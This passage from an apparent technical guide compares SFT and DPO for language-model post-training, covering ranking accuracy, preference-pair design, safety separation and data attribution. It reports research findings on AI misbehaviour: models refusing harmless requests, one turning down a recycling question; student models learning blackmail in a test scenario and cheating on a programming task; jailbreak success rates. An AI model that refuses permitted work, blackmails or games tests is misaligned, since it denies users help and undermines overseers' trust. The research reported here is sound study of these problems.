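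Each answer was scored by its log-probability under the model, and a pair counted as correct if the chosen answer scored higher, so guessing would give 50%. The team trained one copy of Ministral-8B with DPO on 2,540 pairs and another with SFT on the chosen answers from the same pairs. 940 pairs were legal, and the other 1,600 came from ContextualJudgeBench, a general benchmark of the same kind. Both copies had the same LoRA settings, learning rate and number of passes through the data.

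| Test | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextualJudgeBench (373 pairs) | 56.8% | 60.3% | 72.7% |
| LegalRewardBench (156 pairs) | 56.4% | 58.3% | 91.7% |

Their explanation is that SFT does little to hold down the probability of similar rejected answers, as the previous section showed, whereas DPO directly widens the gap between chosen and rejected answers. The main reason for caution is that DPO trained almost exactly the quantity the test measured. The team did not check whether the DPO model wrote better legal answers.

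Some details of the comparison also favoured DPO. The SFT loss covered the prompt as well as the answer, which meant that much of the SFT run went into predicting retrieved passages. The team had chosen the shared training settings by comparing DPO runs.

The 91.7% depends heavily on how the team rewrote the legal pairs. In the original pairs, abstentions averaged about 11 tokens and the answers paired with them about 100, so length could outweigh content in the scores. The team used a language model to expand short chosen abstentions and to replace short rejected ones with confident answers from general knowledge. They used the same instructions for the training and test pairs, so DPO could have learned to recognise the style of the rewrites. On 280 legal pairs that included the 156 in the table, the untrained model scored 59.3%, DPO on the original legal pairs scored 61.9%, and DPO on the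 rewritten pairs scored 81.8%.

The ContextualJudgeBench result is more reliable because its pairs kept their original wording. The DPO model preferred abstaining in 78% of pairs when the passages did not contain the answer, up from 30%, and preferred answering in 93% when they did, up from 74%. DPO had therefore not simply made abstentions more probable everywhere. But accuracy on pairs of faithful and unfaithful summaries stayed at 56.8%, so the model had not become better at spotting unsupported claims in a summary.

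Some of the improvement carried over to yes-or-no questions on US housing law. The untrained model gave "Yes" the higher score on almost every question. DPO raised its accuracy from 54.2% to 70.4%, but it raised the accuracy of two larger Qwen models by less than 3 points. This comparison did not include an SFT model.

### Why DPO leaves many wrong rankings in place

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found much weaker results for general chat models. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. On one dataset, four preference-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters scored 53–54% after adjusting for length and 40–42% without the adjustment. Unadjusted scores can fall below 50% because chosen answers are often longer.

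The team also tracked Pythia 2.8B during DPO training on HH-RLHF, the human preference dataset described earlier. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, which is where a developer would normally stop, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the rankings that were wrong at the start. Most of the fall in the loss came from wider margins on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

The reason is that DPO measures change from the reference model. Let c be the reference model's lead for the rejected answer:

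$$c=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)$$

If the rejected answer starts with a log-probability lead of c and training produces a margin m, the chosen answer's log-probability minus the rejected answer's is m − c. The ranking is therefore correct only once m exceeds c, which requires the loss to fall from its starting value of 0.69 to below −log σ(βc). The larger the initial lead, the further the loss has to fall.

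| Reference model's lead for the rejected answer, c | Loss at which the ranking changes, with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.007 |

A lead of 20 over 200 tokens takes an average difference of only 0.1 per token. If DPO reaches a margin of 15 on such a pair, the loss falls to 0.20, but the rejected answer is still about 148 times as probable as the chosen one. This problem can go unnoticed if training logs report how often the margin is positive, because a positive margin doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

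Some wrong rankings should survive even perfect training. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a share α of raters prefers the chosen answer, the best possible margin is

$$m^*=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

With β = 0.1, a 60% majority justifies a margin of only 4.1, too small to overturn a lead of 20. A 90% majority justifies a margin of 22, just enough to overturn it. But this limit explains little of the low accuracy. Chen and colleagues calculated that, for a mid-range value of β, perfect training would have given the same four models unadjusted ranking accuracies of 93–99%.

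In the legal experiment, DPO reversed far more rankings. To raise accuracy from 56.8% to 72.7%, it must have corrected at least 37% of the pairs the model initially ranked wrongly. The equivalent figure on the legal test is 81%. Differences in the data probably explain much of this. Chen and colleagues found that hard-to-learn pairs were substantially longer and that easy ones had less ambiguous labels. The legal answers were fairly short and a fixed rule decided which was better, whereas HH-RLHF records people's judgements of open-ended conversations.

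Better ranking does not always lead to better writing. During DPO training of Pythia 2.8B, ranking accuracy and the model's win rate in GPT-4 comparisons at first rose together. As the model moved further from its reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

### Writing good answers more reliably

In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what DPO adds to the answers a model writes itself. Their models solve reasoning problems by writing small logic programs, running them in the Z3 solver and revising them based on the output. The team collected attempts from a teacher model and used SFT on those with a correct answer and a sound program supporting it. They then used DPO to train the models to prefer these attempts to failures and to attempts that reached the right answer with weak support.

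They gave each model four attempts at 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, improved as follows:

| Model | Attempts correct | Problems solved at least once | Problems solved all four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.6% | 97.0% | 64.1% |
| After SFT | 96.0% | 99.5% | 89.2% |
| After SFT and DPO | 97.0% | 99.8% | 91.7% |

SFT produced most of the improvement. The SFT and DPO models both solved 7,213 problems at least once. The DPO model alone solved another 25, and the SFT model alone solved another 8. DPO therefore added a net 17 problems to those solved at least once, but about 180 to those solved every time.

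This pattern suggests that training makes a model choose more consistently among answers it could already produce. Results on a separate set of 180 problems also suggest this. The base model solved 66% with one attempt and 91% with sixteen, so it could already produce many of the right answers. The post-trained model solved 87% with one attempt.

These counts don't rule out the possibility that DPO added new ability. The SFT model had missed only 33 problems, so there were few new ones left to solve, and the DPO model solved 25 of them. But the SFT model may already have been able to solve some of those 25, even though it missed them on all four attempts. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all four 41% of the time.

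The distinction is also partly a matter of degree. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so formally, training only redistributes probability among existing answers. But if training raises the probability of a correct answer from one in a million to one in two, users can get an answer that they could not get in practice before. A useful test of selection is therefore whether the earlier model produces the answer within a realistic number of attempts.

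The gain in consistency may not come from the contrast. On 1,000 problems from five harder benchmarks, Ganguly and colleagues replaced DPO with more SFT, using the same amount of compute. The original SFT model solved 40.9% of the problems on all four attempts, compared with 44.0% after more SFT and 43.9% after DPO. The DPO model solved slightly more problems at least once than the model given more SFT (71.8% against 70.0%). DPO may preserve more variety in the model's attempts, but a difference of 18 problems is weak evidence for this.

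The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, responded differently. The share of problems it solved all four times fell from 97.7% to 97.1% after SFT, then rose to 98.6% after DPO. The control with more SFT used only the 4-billion-parameter model, so it is unclear whether more SFT would also have reversed the larger model's fall.

Some developers already choose the loss for each example according to whether the model can produce a correct output. In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to classify prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. After an initial round of SFT, the model made three attempts at each training example. The team used more SFT on the examples it always got wrong, because it had produced no correct output to use as the chosen answer. On examples it got right once or twice, they used DPO to train it to prefer its correct outputs to its incorrect ones.

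The average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.860 to 0.864 after the extra SFT and to 0.878 after DPO. Liu and colleagues did not try SFT on the examples reserved for DPO, so their result shows that the combination works, but not that DPO was better than SFT for those examples.

### Separating harmful prompts from harmless ones

To refuse only harmful requests, a model has to distinguish them from harmless ones. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied how this distinction appears inside a small transformer trained on an artificial language in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*. Each prompt combined tasks with a text, and some combinations counted as unsafe, much as asking a model to design a bomb is harmful but asking it to design a bicycle is not. Safety training taught the model to carry out safe tasks and to respond to unsafe ones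 with a special token that stood for a refusal.

The team compared SFT, DPO and unlearning, which adds a term to the SFT loss to make the bad answer less probable. For each prompt, they measured how far the model's internal activations were from the average for unsafe prompts, then subtracted their distance from the average for safe prompts. This score should be positive for safe prompts and negative for unsafe ones. The separation is the difference between the two groups' average scores.

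SFT, DPO and unlearning all separated the groups, especially in the deeper layers. DPO and unlearning separated them more than SFT did. Raising DPO's learning rate tenfold also widened the separation, so some of the difference between methods may reflect how much each one changed the model.

Jain and colleagues found a similar separation in real models when they compared the pretrained versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with their chat versions. The chat versions had been through several kinds of training, any of which could have contributed, so the comparison can't identify the cause.

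### Contrast between answers or between prompts

The SFT data in this experiment contained no bad answers, but it included both safe and unsafe prompts, which required different responses. A short calculation shows why training on such data can be enough for a model to separate good answers from bad.

Suppose the first token of an answer can only begin a refusal or a helpful reply, and SFT trains the model to refuse 95% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones. The log-odds of refusal, log(p/(1 − p)), must then be +2.94 after a harmful prompt and −2.94 after a harmless one. Since the model computes these log-odds from the hidden state and the two token vectors, we have

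$$(v_{\text{refuse}}-v_{\text{help}})\cdot(h_{\text{harmful}}-h_{\text{harmless}})=5.89$$

Here v_refuse and v_help are the vectors of the two tokens, and h_harmful and h_harmless are the hidden states after the two prompts. The hidden states have to differ even though the loss contains no rejected answers. If the training data had contained only harmful prompts, the model could have reached the same refusal rate on them by refusing everything, even with identical hidden states after both prompts.

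Another result from Jain and colleagues suggests that SFT and DPO can differ more in how strongly they change a model than in the kind of change they make. When the researchers extended the change that SFT had made to the model's weights further in the same direction, the model became more resistant to attacks and still performed well on safe prompts. SFT had therefore moved the weights in a useful direction without any rejected answers, but not as far as it could have.

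The data also matter when the loss is contrastive. Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, argue that RLHF and its variants estimate a divergence, a measure of how much the distribution of good answers differs from that of bad ones. One version of their approach uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{D^+}[r_\theta]+\mathbb{E}_{D^-}\bigl[e^{\,r_\theta-1}\bigr],\qquad r_\theta=\beta\,\Delta(y)$$

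where D⁺ is the distribution of good answers with their prompts, D⁻ is that of bad ones, and r_θ is the reward implied by the model's change from its reference. If an answer has probability density p⁺ among the good ones and p⁻ among the bad ones, the loss is lowest when r_θ = 1 + log(p⁺/p⁻). Substituting this back gives a loss of −KL(D⁺‖D⁻). The more the two distributions differ, the lower the loss can go and the more the rewards vary. If they are identical, the best reward is 1 for every answer, and the model learns nothing about which answers are better.

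The theory helps to explain why the choice of pairs affects how well a model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. In compliance-refusal data, each pair contains a helpful answer and a refusal, and which is better depends on whether the prompt is harmful, so the model has to tell the prompts apart. In ordinary preference data, both answers may be refusals, and the better one may just be more polite. Haldar and colleagues found that compliance-refusal data produced stronger separation and better safety than ordinary data, as this reasoning would predict.

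These results suggest that a contrast between prompts is enough to produce some separation, and that a contrast between answers can widen it. To measure the two effects properly, researchers would need to run SFT and DPO with and without harmless prompts, keeping the overall change to the model similar across runs. None of these papers reports such an experiment.

Contrastive methods also differ widely from one another. In *f-GRPO & Beyond*, Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on compliance-refusal data with a range of losses. They measured separation by the Bhattacharyya distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. The table below compares some of the results with the success rate of attacks from the SALAD benchmark.

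| Method | Separation | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 2.48 | Not reported |
| GRPO | 4.62 | 66.5% |
| DPO | 5.77 | 78.9% |
| KTO | 5.99 | 68.4% |
| f-GRPO, Pearson divergence | 6.31 | 17.0% |
| BCO | 8.53 | 45.0% |
| Direct divergence loss, Pearson | 17.33 | 16.2% |
| Hybrid, reverse KL divergence | 16.65 | 4.8% |
| Hybrid, total variation divergence | 18.04 | 30.0% |

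GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and favours those with above-average rewards. f-GRPO replaces GRPO's objective with a divergence, and the hybrids combine f-GRPO with training on recorded good and bad answers. KTO and BCO also train on recorded answers, but they use a good or bad label for each answer instead of comparing pairs, as DPO does. Both separated the prompts at least as well as DPO, so pairing the answers was not necessary.

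The direct divergence losses used the same kind of recorded data as DPO, but one of them produced three times as much separation. The table doesn't include an SFT model, so we can't tell from it how much of the separation requires training on bad answers.

Separation is also only a rough guide to safety. DPO and the Pearson version of f-GRPO had similar separations, but attacks succeeded 79% of the time against one and 17% against the other. The widest separation in the table came with an attack success rate of 30%, while a slightly narrower one came with 5%.

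Wider separation between good and bad answers also doesn't rule out needless refusals. GRPO nearly doubled the 7-billion-parameter model's separation, but a smaller model trained with GRPO refused harmless requests as well as harmful ones. When asked how recycling could reduce a person's carbon footprint, it replied that it could not support anything that violates human rights.

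## Choosing the demonstrations and the answer pairs

SFT teaches whatever its demonstrations have in common, and DPO amplifies whatever separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones. Either method can therefore teach unintended habits, such as refusing too often or adding links to every answer.

### How many safety demonstrations

In 2023, many open chat models were trained on general instructions with few or no safety examples. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, tested how many safety examples a model needs. They added between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions to 20,000 general ones. Each harmful instruction came with a safe answer written by GPT-3.5-turbo, in most cases a refusal. They then ran SFT on LLaMA 7B and two other models.

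Without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the team checked by hand. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, about 2–5% of the data, made its answers much less harmful without a clear loss on general benchmarks. With 2,000, it responded too cautiously to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of *XSTest*, such as a question about where to shoot a photo.

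The form of the examples also mattered. Models trained on harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on requests to write a guide to breaking in.

These amounts come from small, early models and may not suit current ones. The false refusals probably have a more general cause. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the data had too few harmless prompts that look harmful, so the model could fit the data by refusing any prompt with an alarming word.

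### What a model inherits from its teacher

Developers often use a teacher model to write the demonstrations, and the student model trained on them can learn more than the developers intended. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026) suggests that such effects can last through later training. The team ran only SFT on the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released models, which had also been through later training. The SFT-only and released models scored similarly on harmful compliance, needless refusals and cheating on a programming task. The team does not claim that this result holds for other model families.

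A second post, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), traced two unwanted traits to the teacher: doubting that the year was 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The team trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the SFT data for Ai2's open model Olmo 3. Both traits appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but they largely disappeared when the team used the dataset's original answers, which two other models had written.

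Date confusion depended mainly on 734 prompts where one of the answers mentioned a date, and blackmail on 540 where one of the answers involved role-play. Dropping these obvious examples had almost no effect, but replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed the trait. One plausible reason is that the replacements show the student what else to do on such prompts, whereas if the prompts are dropped, it generalises from Gemini's other answers.

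Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), found a similar problem with other habits. They fine-tuned a partly trained Olmo 3 on about 25,000 SFT examples, ranked the examples by their estimated influence on a behaviour, and retrained without the top 10% or 25%. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples told users that their feelings were valid, yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say this less often. Changing the answers did not always work either, since the model still used bold text after the researchers removed it from the training data.

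Refusal was the main exception. Filtering reduced it, and training on coding or reasoning problems alone did not produce it. Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had already learned most of the other habits before SFT, as part of a general assistant style. Their experiment used LoRA and only 1% of the data, so a full SFT run might give different results. Still, the results suggest that developers can control refusals through the demonstrations more easily than tone or formatting.

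### The quality of the chosen and rejected answers

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the chosen answer matters most in a preference pair. They collected five answers to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model and trained an 8-billion-parameter SFT model on different pairs of these answers. The table gives results for prompts from UltraFeedback. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to a reference model's, adjusted for length.

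| Chosen over rejected | AlpacaEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7 | 46.8 |
| Low over worst | 25.8 | 56.1 |
| Medium over worst | 26.7 | 58.0 |
| High over worst | 30.9 | 61.3 |
| Best over worst | 36.5 | 62.2 |
| Best over low | 34.5 | 58.6 |
| Best over medium | 34.2 | 59.4 |
| Best over high | 33.6 | 58.7 |

Improving the chosen answer from low to best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval, while changing the rejected answer from high to worst added only 2.9. On TruthfulQA the gains were closer, at 6.1 and 3.5 points, so the rejected answer may matter more for truthfulness than for general chat. The reward model scored overall quality, so pairs labelled for factual accuracy could give different results. On a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, TruthfulQA scores stayed between 47 and 49 whichever answers the team used.

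### When DPO nearly reduces to SFT

Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO comes close to SFT under certain conditions. The chosen answers must come from a fixed source, the current model must write a fresh rejected answer at every step, and β must be small. Every pair then keeps roughly its starting weight of β/2, and the part of the DPO gradient that pushes the rejected answers down averages to zero, because the model's own probabilities always sum to one:

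$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr]=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=0$$

Lowering the probability of random samples from the model therefore has no effect on average, which leaves only the SFT step on the chosen answers. A more exact expansion adds a smaller term, −(β²/4)∇KL(π_θ‖π_ref), which pulls the model back towards the reference model.

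When the team tested this prediction on UltraFeedback, DPO with rejected answers freshly sampled from the model scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval and 58.0 on TruthfulQA. More SFT on the same chosen answers scored 35.8 and 57.1. But ordinary DPO, which paired those chosen answers with the worst recorded ones, reached 62.2 on TruthfulQA. Deliberately bad rejected answers seem to have raised the TruthfulQA score more than the model's own samples did.

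The theorem covers only unfiltered samples. If the developer keeps only the model's wrong answers, the downward push no longer cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta,\ y\text{ wrong}}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr]=\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\text{wrong}\mid x)$$

DPO then directly lowers the model's total probability of being wrong, so on-policy pairs are more useful when someone has checked the answers. The cancellation also fails after the first step if the developer collects all the rejected answers before training, because the model soon differs from the one that generated them.

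Borrowed pairs, whose answers come from other models or people, require no fresh sampling but may not contain the mistakes the model makes. Pan and colleagues mixed on-policy rejected answers into borrowed data. When the chosen answers were good, a 10% share raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4 but lowered TruthfulQA from 58.6 to 56.7. When the chosen answers were poor, AlpacaEval rose by only about 2 points and TruthfulQA hardly changed.

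### Learning from the gap between two answers

Olmo 3's developers built preference pairs on a different idea, called delta learning. A strong model writes the chosen answer and a much weaker one writes the rejected answer. The model being trained can learn from the gap between them even if neither answer is excellent, or better than what it could already write.

Another result from Pan and colleagues helps to show when this could work. If the chosen and rejected answers come independently from distributions π_c and π_r, the model with the lowest possible DPO loss is

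$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

An answer gains probability if it is more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones, however good or bad it is. Suppose that answers differ only in being right or wrong, that the model is already right 70% of the time, and that the chosen answers are right only 60% of the time. With β = 1, the formula gives these results:

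| Training data | Share of right answers at the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| SFT on the chosen answers | 60% |
| DPO, with rejected answers sampled from the model itself (70% right) | 60% |
| DPO, with rejected answers from a weaker model (30% right) | 89% |
| DPO, with only the model's wrong answers as rejected answers | 100% |

Pan and colleagues think it is unreasonable to expect a model to become much better than its chosen answers. In this example, their view holds when the rejected answers are ordinary samples from the model, but not when they come from a weaker source. The calculation assumes that training can set each answer's probability freely. A language model's shared parameters prevent this, so real gains should be smaller.

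The UltraFeedback experiment fits the idea, because pairing even low-quality answers with the worst ones raised the TruthfulQA score from 46.8 to 56.1. But those low-quality answers may still have been better than the model's own, and the team did not run SFT on them alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the gap between the paired answers.

By the same formula, training can amplify an accidental difference between chosen and rejected answers. If 60% of chosen answers and 40% of rejected ones contain a link, and nothing else differs, a model that starts by adding links half the time would add them 69% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1. Training usually stops long before this point, but it still pushes the model towards adding links.

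### Hard negatives in code completion

A hard negative makes it harder for the model to succeed by learning such accidental differences. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) made hard negatives for models that fill gaps in code. They took real code from public repositories and used the developer's own line as the chosen answer. Three strong models then wrote wrong versions of that line by inventing a plausible method, parameter, variable or import.

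The team compared three methods on the same 100,000 pairs. SFT used only the chosen code in each pair, while DPO and ORPO also used the rejected code. ORPO's joint loss is the SFT loss plus a penalty on the rejected code. The table shows how often each model reproduced the developer's code exactly on Delulu, a benchmark of 1,950 tasks designed to make models invent names.

| Model | Before training | SFT | ORPO | DPO | DPO, cut to the correct number of lines |
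|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 45.9% | 58.7% | 59.7% | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| 7 billion parameters | 42.9% | 61.7% | 62.4% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Erfanian and colleagues suggest, as one of two explanations, that SFT matched ORPO because the hard negatives were at the right level of difficulty, so the selected correct answers contained most of the useful information. But the main SFT run used examples that were not selected by difficulty, and it never used the rejected code. A simpler reading is that training on the correct code was enough to match ORPO.

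They tested selection by difficulty in a smaller experiment. Three model judges assessed each wrong completion without being told it was wrong, and the team grouped the examples by how many judges the wrong completion fooled. SFT on 5,000 correct completions from the easiest group scored 32.7%, compared with 37.4% for the middle group and 37.7% for the hardest. Hard negatives can therefore help to choose SFT examples, even though SFT never trains on them. However, all three models scored lower than the untrained one, and the differences between groups were below one point in earlier runs with about 16,600 examples per group.

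Their other explanation is that the DPO model did not learn when to stop. SFT trains the model on short completions that end exactly where the gap ends, whereas DPO can reward any text that differs from the rejected answer, even if it runs on too long. The last column of the table shows the results of testing this by cutting off extra lines. For the larger model, this recovered only 1.6 of the 37.5 points that separated DPO from SFT, so most of the failure must have another cause.

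Likelihood displacement is a plausible explanation. The two answers often differed by a single name, and Razin and colleagues found the most displacement in pairs with similar hidden states. ORPO's SFT term would have protected it from displacement. Erfanian and colleagues do not report the log-probabilities that could confirm this. They also ran DPO only once per model size and do not give the value of β, so poor settings could also explain the result. The result is a good reason to include SFT as a baseline, but weak evidence against DPO in general.

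### Tracing unwanted behaviour to particular pairs

Even carefully built preference data can weaken safety training. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found that safety-related values in Olmo 3 7B Instruct became stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO. Developers can sometimes trace such a change to particular pairs by comparing the model's internal activations.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from an interpretability company, describes the method for the earlier model OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, this model complied with some harmful requests that it had refused after SFT, but only if they came with a formatting instruction. One example asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, in no more than 50 words. The researchers traced the change as follows:

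1. They collected 150 such requests that the SFT model refused and the DPO model fulfilled.
2. They ran both answers to each request through the SFT model and averaged the activations over the tokens. Subtracting the refusal's average from the compliant answer's, then averaging over all the requests, gave a behaviour vector b.
3. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, they subtracted the rejected answer's average activations from the chosen answer's, giving a vector d.
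4. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between b and d, which is highest when the two vectors point the same way.
5. They changed the highest-ranked pairs, repeated DPO from the SFT model and measured harmful compliance again.

In most of the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen answer fulfilled a harmful or explicit request and the rejected answer refused it. Removing the top 30,000 pairs cut the harmful response rate by 63% without hurting mathematics or instruction-following, or increasing needless refusals. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs cut the rate by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics. Removing all answers from four of the 20 models that generated the data cut the rate by 84%.

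Retraining makes this evidence causal, whereas a high similarity score alone could be a coincidence. But swapping labels automatically is risky, because some refusals in the data were mistakes. In one of the lowest-ranked pairs, the chosen answer refused to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show.

This method starts from a known problem, whereas Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to find problems before training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They looked for groups of features that were more active in chosen answers than in rejected ones, and used these differences to predict how much each group would change during DPO. Their main experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, Olmo 3's post-training data. The predictions explained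 90% of the variation in these changes overall, but only 58% when they concerned particular kinds of prompt. The team tested the predictions on prompts from Dolci, so they may be less accurate on unfamiliar ones.

Ai2 described the work in September 2026. DPO had improved general abilities but made the model more likely to fulfil harmful requests, including ones presented as fiction. Goodfire traced part of this change to pairs that favoured compliance over refusal. Its *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) reports that correcting the data kept the general gains without weakening safety. After DPO, the model also added more links to answers on sensitive topics, and almost all of them were invented. Goodfire's changes only partly reduced these links, and the company expects to need other methods, such as rewriting the answers.

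### One prompt, three training records

Take a user who asks, "Can I mix bleach and vinegar to clean my shower?" A developer could turn this prompt into any of the following records:

| Record | Demonstrated or chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | No. Together they give off chlorine gas, which can damage your lungs. Use only one, and rinse it away fully before using the other. | None |
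| Weak pair | Great question! Cleaning products can be risky, so it pays to be careful. You'll find everything you need in this official safety guide, followed by a link that nobody has checked. | I can't help with chemicals. |
| Strong pair | The same answer as in the demonstration | Yes, if you open a window. Vinegar helps bleach to remove mould, and any fumes are harmless once you rinse the shower. |

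The weak pair's chosen response doesn't answer the question. It differs from the rejected one in its length, warmth, link and lack of a refusal, so DPO could reward any of these without teaching the model about chlorine gas.

In the strong pair, both answers are short, direct and similar in tone, and they differ mainly in whether the advice is correct and safe. The rejected answer is most useful if the model being trained wrote it, because the pair then targets a mistake the model makes. The two answers also differ by much more than one word, which should reduce the risk of displacement. Since the chosen answer is good enough to serve as a demonstration, the developer can also use it in an SFT term.

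The dataset also needs a harmless prompt that looks similar, such as whether it is safe to mix baking soda and vinegar. The chosen answer should say yes and explain that the fizz is carbon dioxide, and the rejected answer should be a needless warning or refusal. Without this pair, the model could learn to say no to every question about mixing cleaning products.

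## Choosing the order and form of the combination

A developer who has both demonstrations and preference pairs can use them in five main ways. SFT followed by DPO is the usual choice and a reasonable default for a pretrained model. The other four are worth considering when the second stage undoes some of the first stage's training, when DPO makes good answers less probable, or when memory and time are limited.

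| Recipe | Procedure | Cost | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | Train on good answers | One run, one model in memory | The model rarely produces the right kind of answer | Similar bad answers also gain probability |
| DPO alone | Train on pairs from the start | One run, plus a frozen reference model | The model already follows instructions, or only has to pick a label | A pretrained model may not learn the format of an answer |
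| SFT, then DPO | Use the SFT model as the starting point and the reference | Two runs | Both kinds of data exist | Forgetting the demonstrations; likelihood displacement |
| Joint loss | Add an SFT term to the preference loss | One run, or a small addition to the DPO stage | The chosen answers are good enough to imitate | Copying the flaws of the chosen answers |
| Separate or alternating training | Merge two separately trained models, or switch between the losses step by step | Two runs and a merge, or one run on two datasets | The second stage causes forgetting | A bad merge can be worse than no training |

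### Why SFT usually comes first

The best-known evidence for this order comes from *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), which compared four ways of training a chat model from the pretrained Mistral 7B. SFT used about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5, and DPO used the UltraFeedback pairs. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates answers in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, while the AlpacaEval scores here are win rates against an older OpenAI model.

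| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the chosen answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

The model trained with DPO alone had trouble with the conversation format. In one example, it answered a riddle correctly, then kept printing the markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next. The two answers in a preference pair usually end the same way, so comparing them teaches the model little about when to stop, whereas SFT trains it directly on where an answer ends.

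This table provides weaker evidence for adding DPO after SFT. The AlpacaEval gain of 0.4 points is well within the standard error of about 1.2, so the evidence is mostly the higher MT-Bench score. Tunstall and colleagues got their best model from one pass of SFT and three of DPO. When they ran SFT for longer, extended DPO training made the model worse.

*PAFT* (Pentyala, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the same pretrained model and the same two datasets, but found that DPO alone worked well, averaging 63.3% on six benchmarks, against 60.7% for SFT alone and 60.9% before any training. The results probably differ because five of the six benchmarks are multiple choice, and a model can choose an answer without knowing how to take turns or when to stop.

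Whether DPO needs an SFT stage depends partly on what the model still has to learn. A released chat model can often go straight to DPO because its developer has already taught it the chat format.

### When pairs carry the same signal as labels

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (March 2026) found a task on which DPO hardly needed SFT. They trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. For DPO, they used the correct label as the chosen answer and the wrong label as the rejected one.

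| Training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT alone | 89.87% |
| DPO alone | 89.46% |
| Three passes of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| Nine passes of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

Each figure comes from a single run, and Feng and Yang used the same development set to pick each run's best checkpoint and to score it. Adding DPO to SFT gained 0.18 points, or about 73 of the set's 40,430 questions, which is so small a difference that it could easily be chance.

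The close match between SFT and DPO follows almost directly from the mathematics. With only two labels, whose scores are z_correct and z_wrong, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\log\sigma(z_{\text{correct}}-z_{\text{wrong}}),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,(z_{\text{correct}}-z_{\text{wrong}})\bigr)$$

Feng and Yang wrote the DPO loss without a reference model, so it differs from the SFT loss only in the factor β, and both train the model to make the same distinction. But with open-ended answers, SFT also moves probability away from all answers outside the pair.

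In the same study, the choice of loss affected accuracy less than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Switching from LoRA to full fine-tuning raised accuracy by about 2 points after SFT and 1.6 points after DPO, several times the gain from adding DPO to a fully fine-tuned model.

### How an SFT term protects the chosen answer

The simplest joint loss adds SFT on the chosen answer to DPO, with a weight α:

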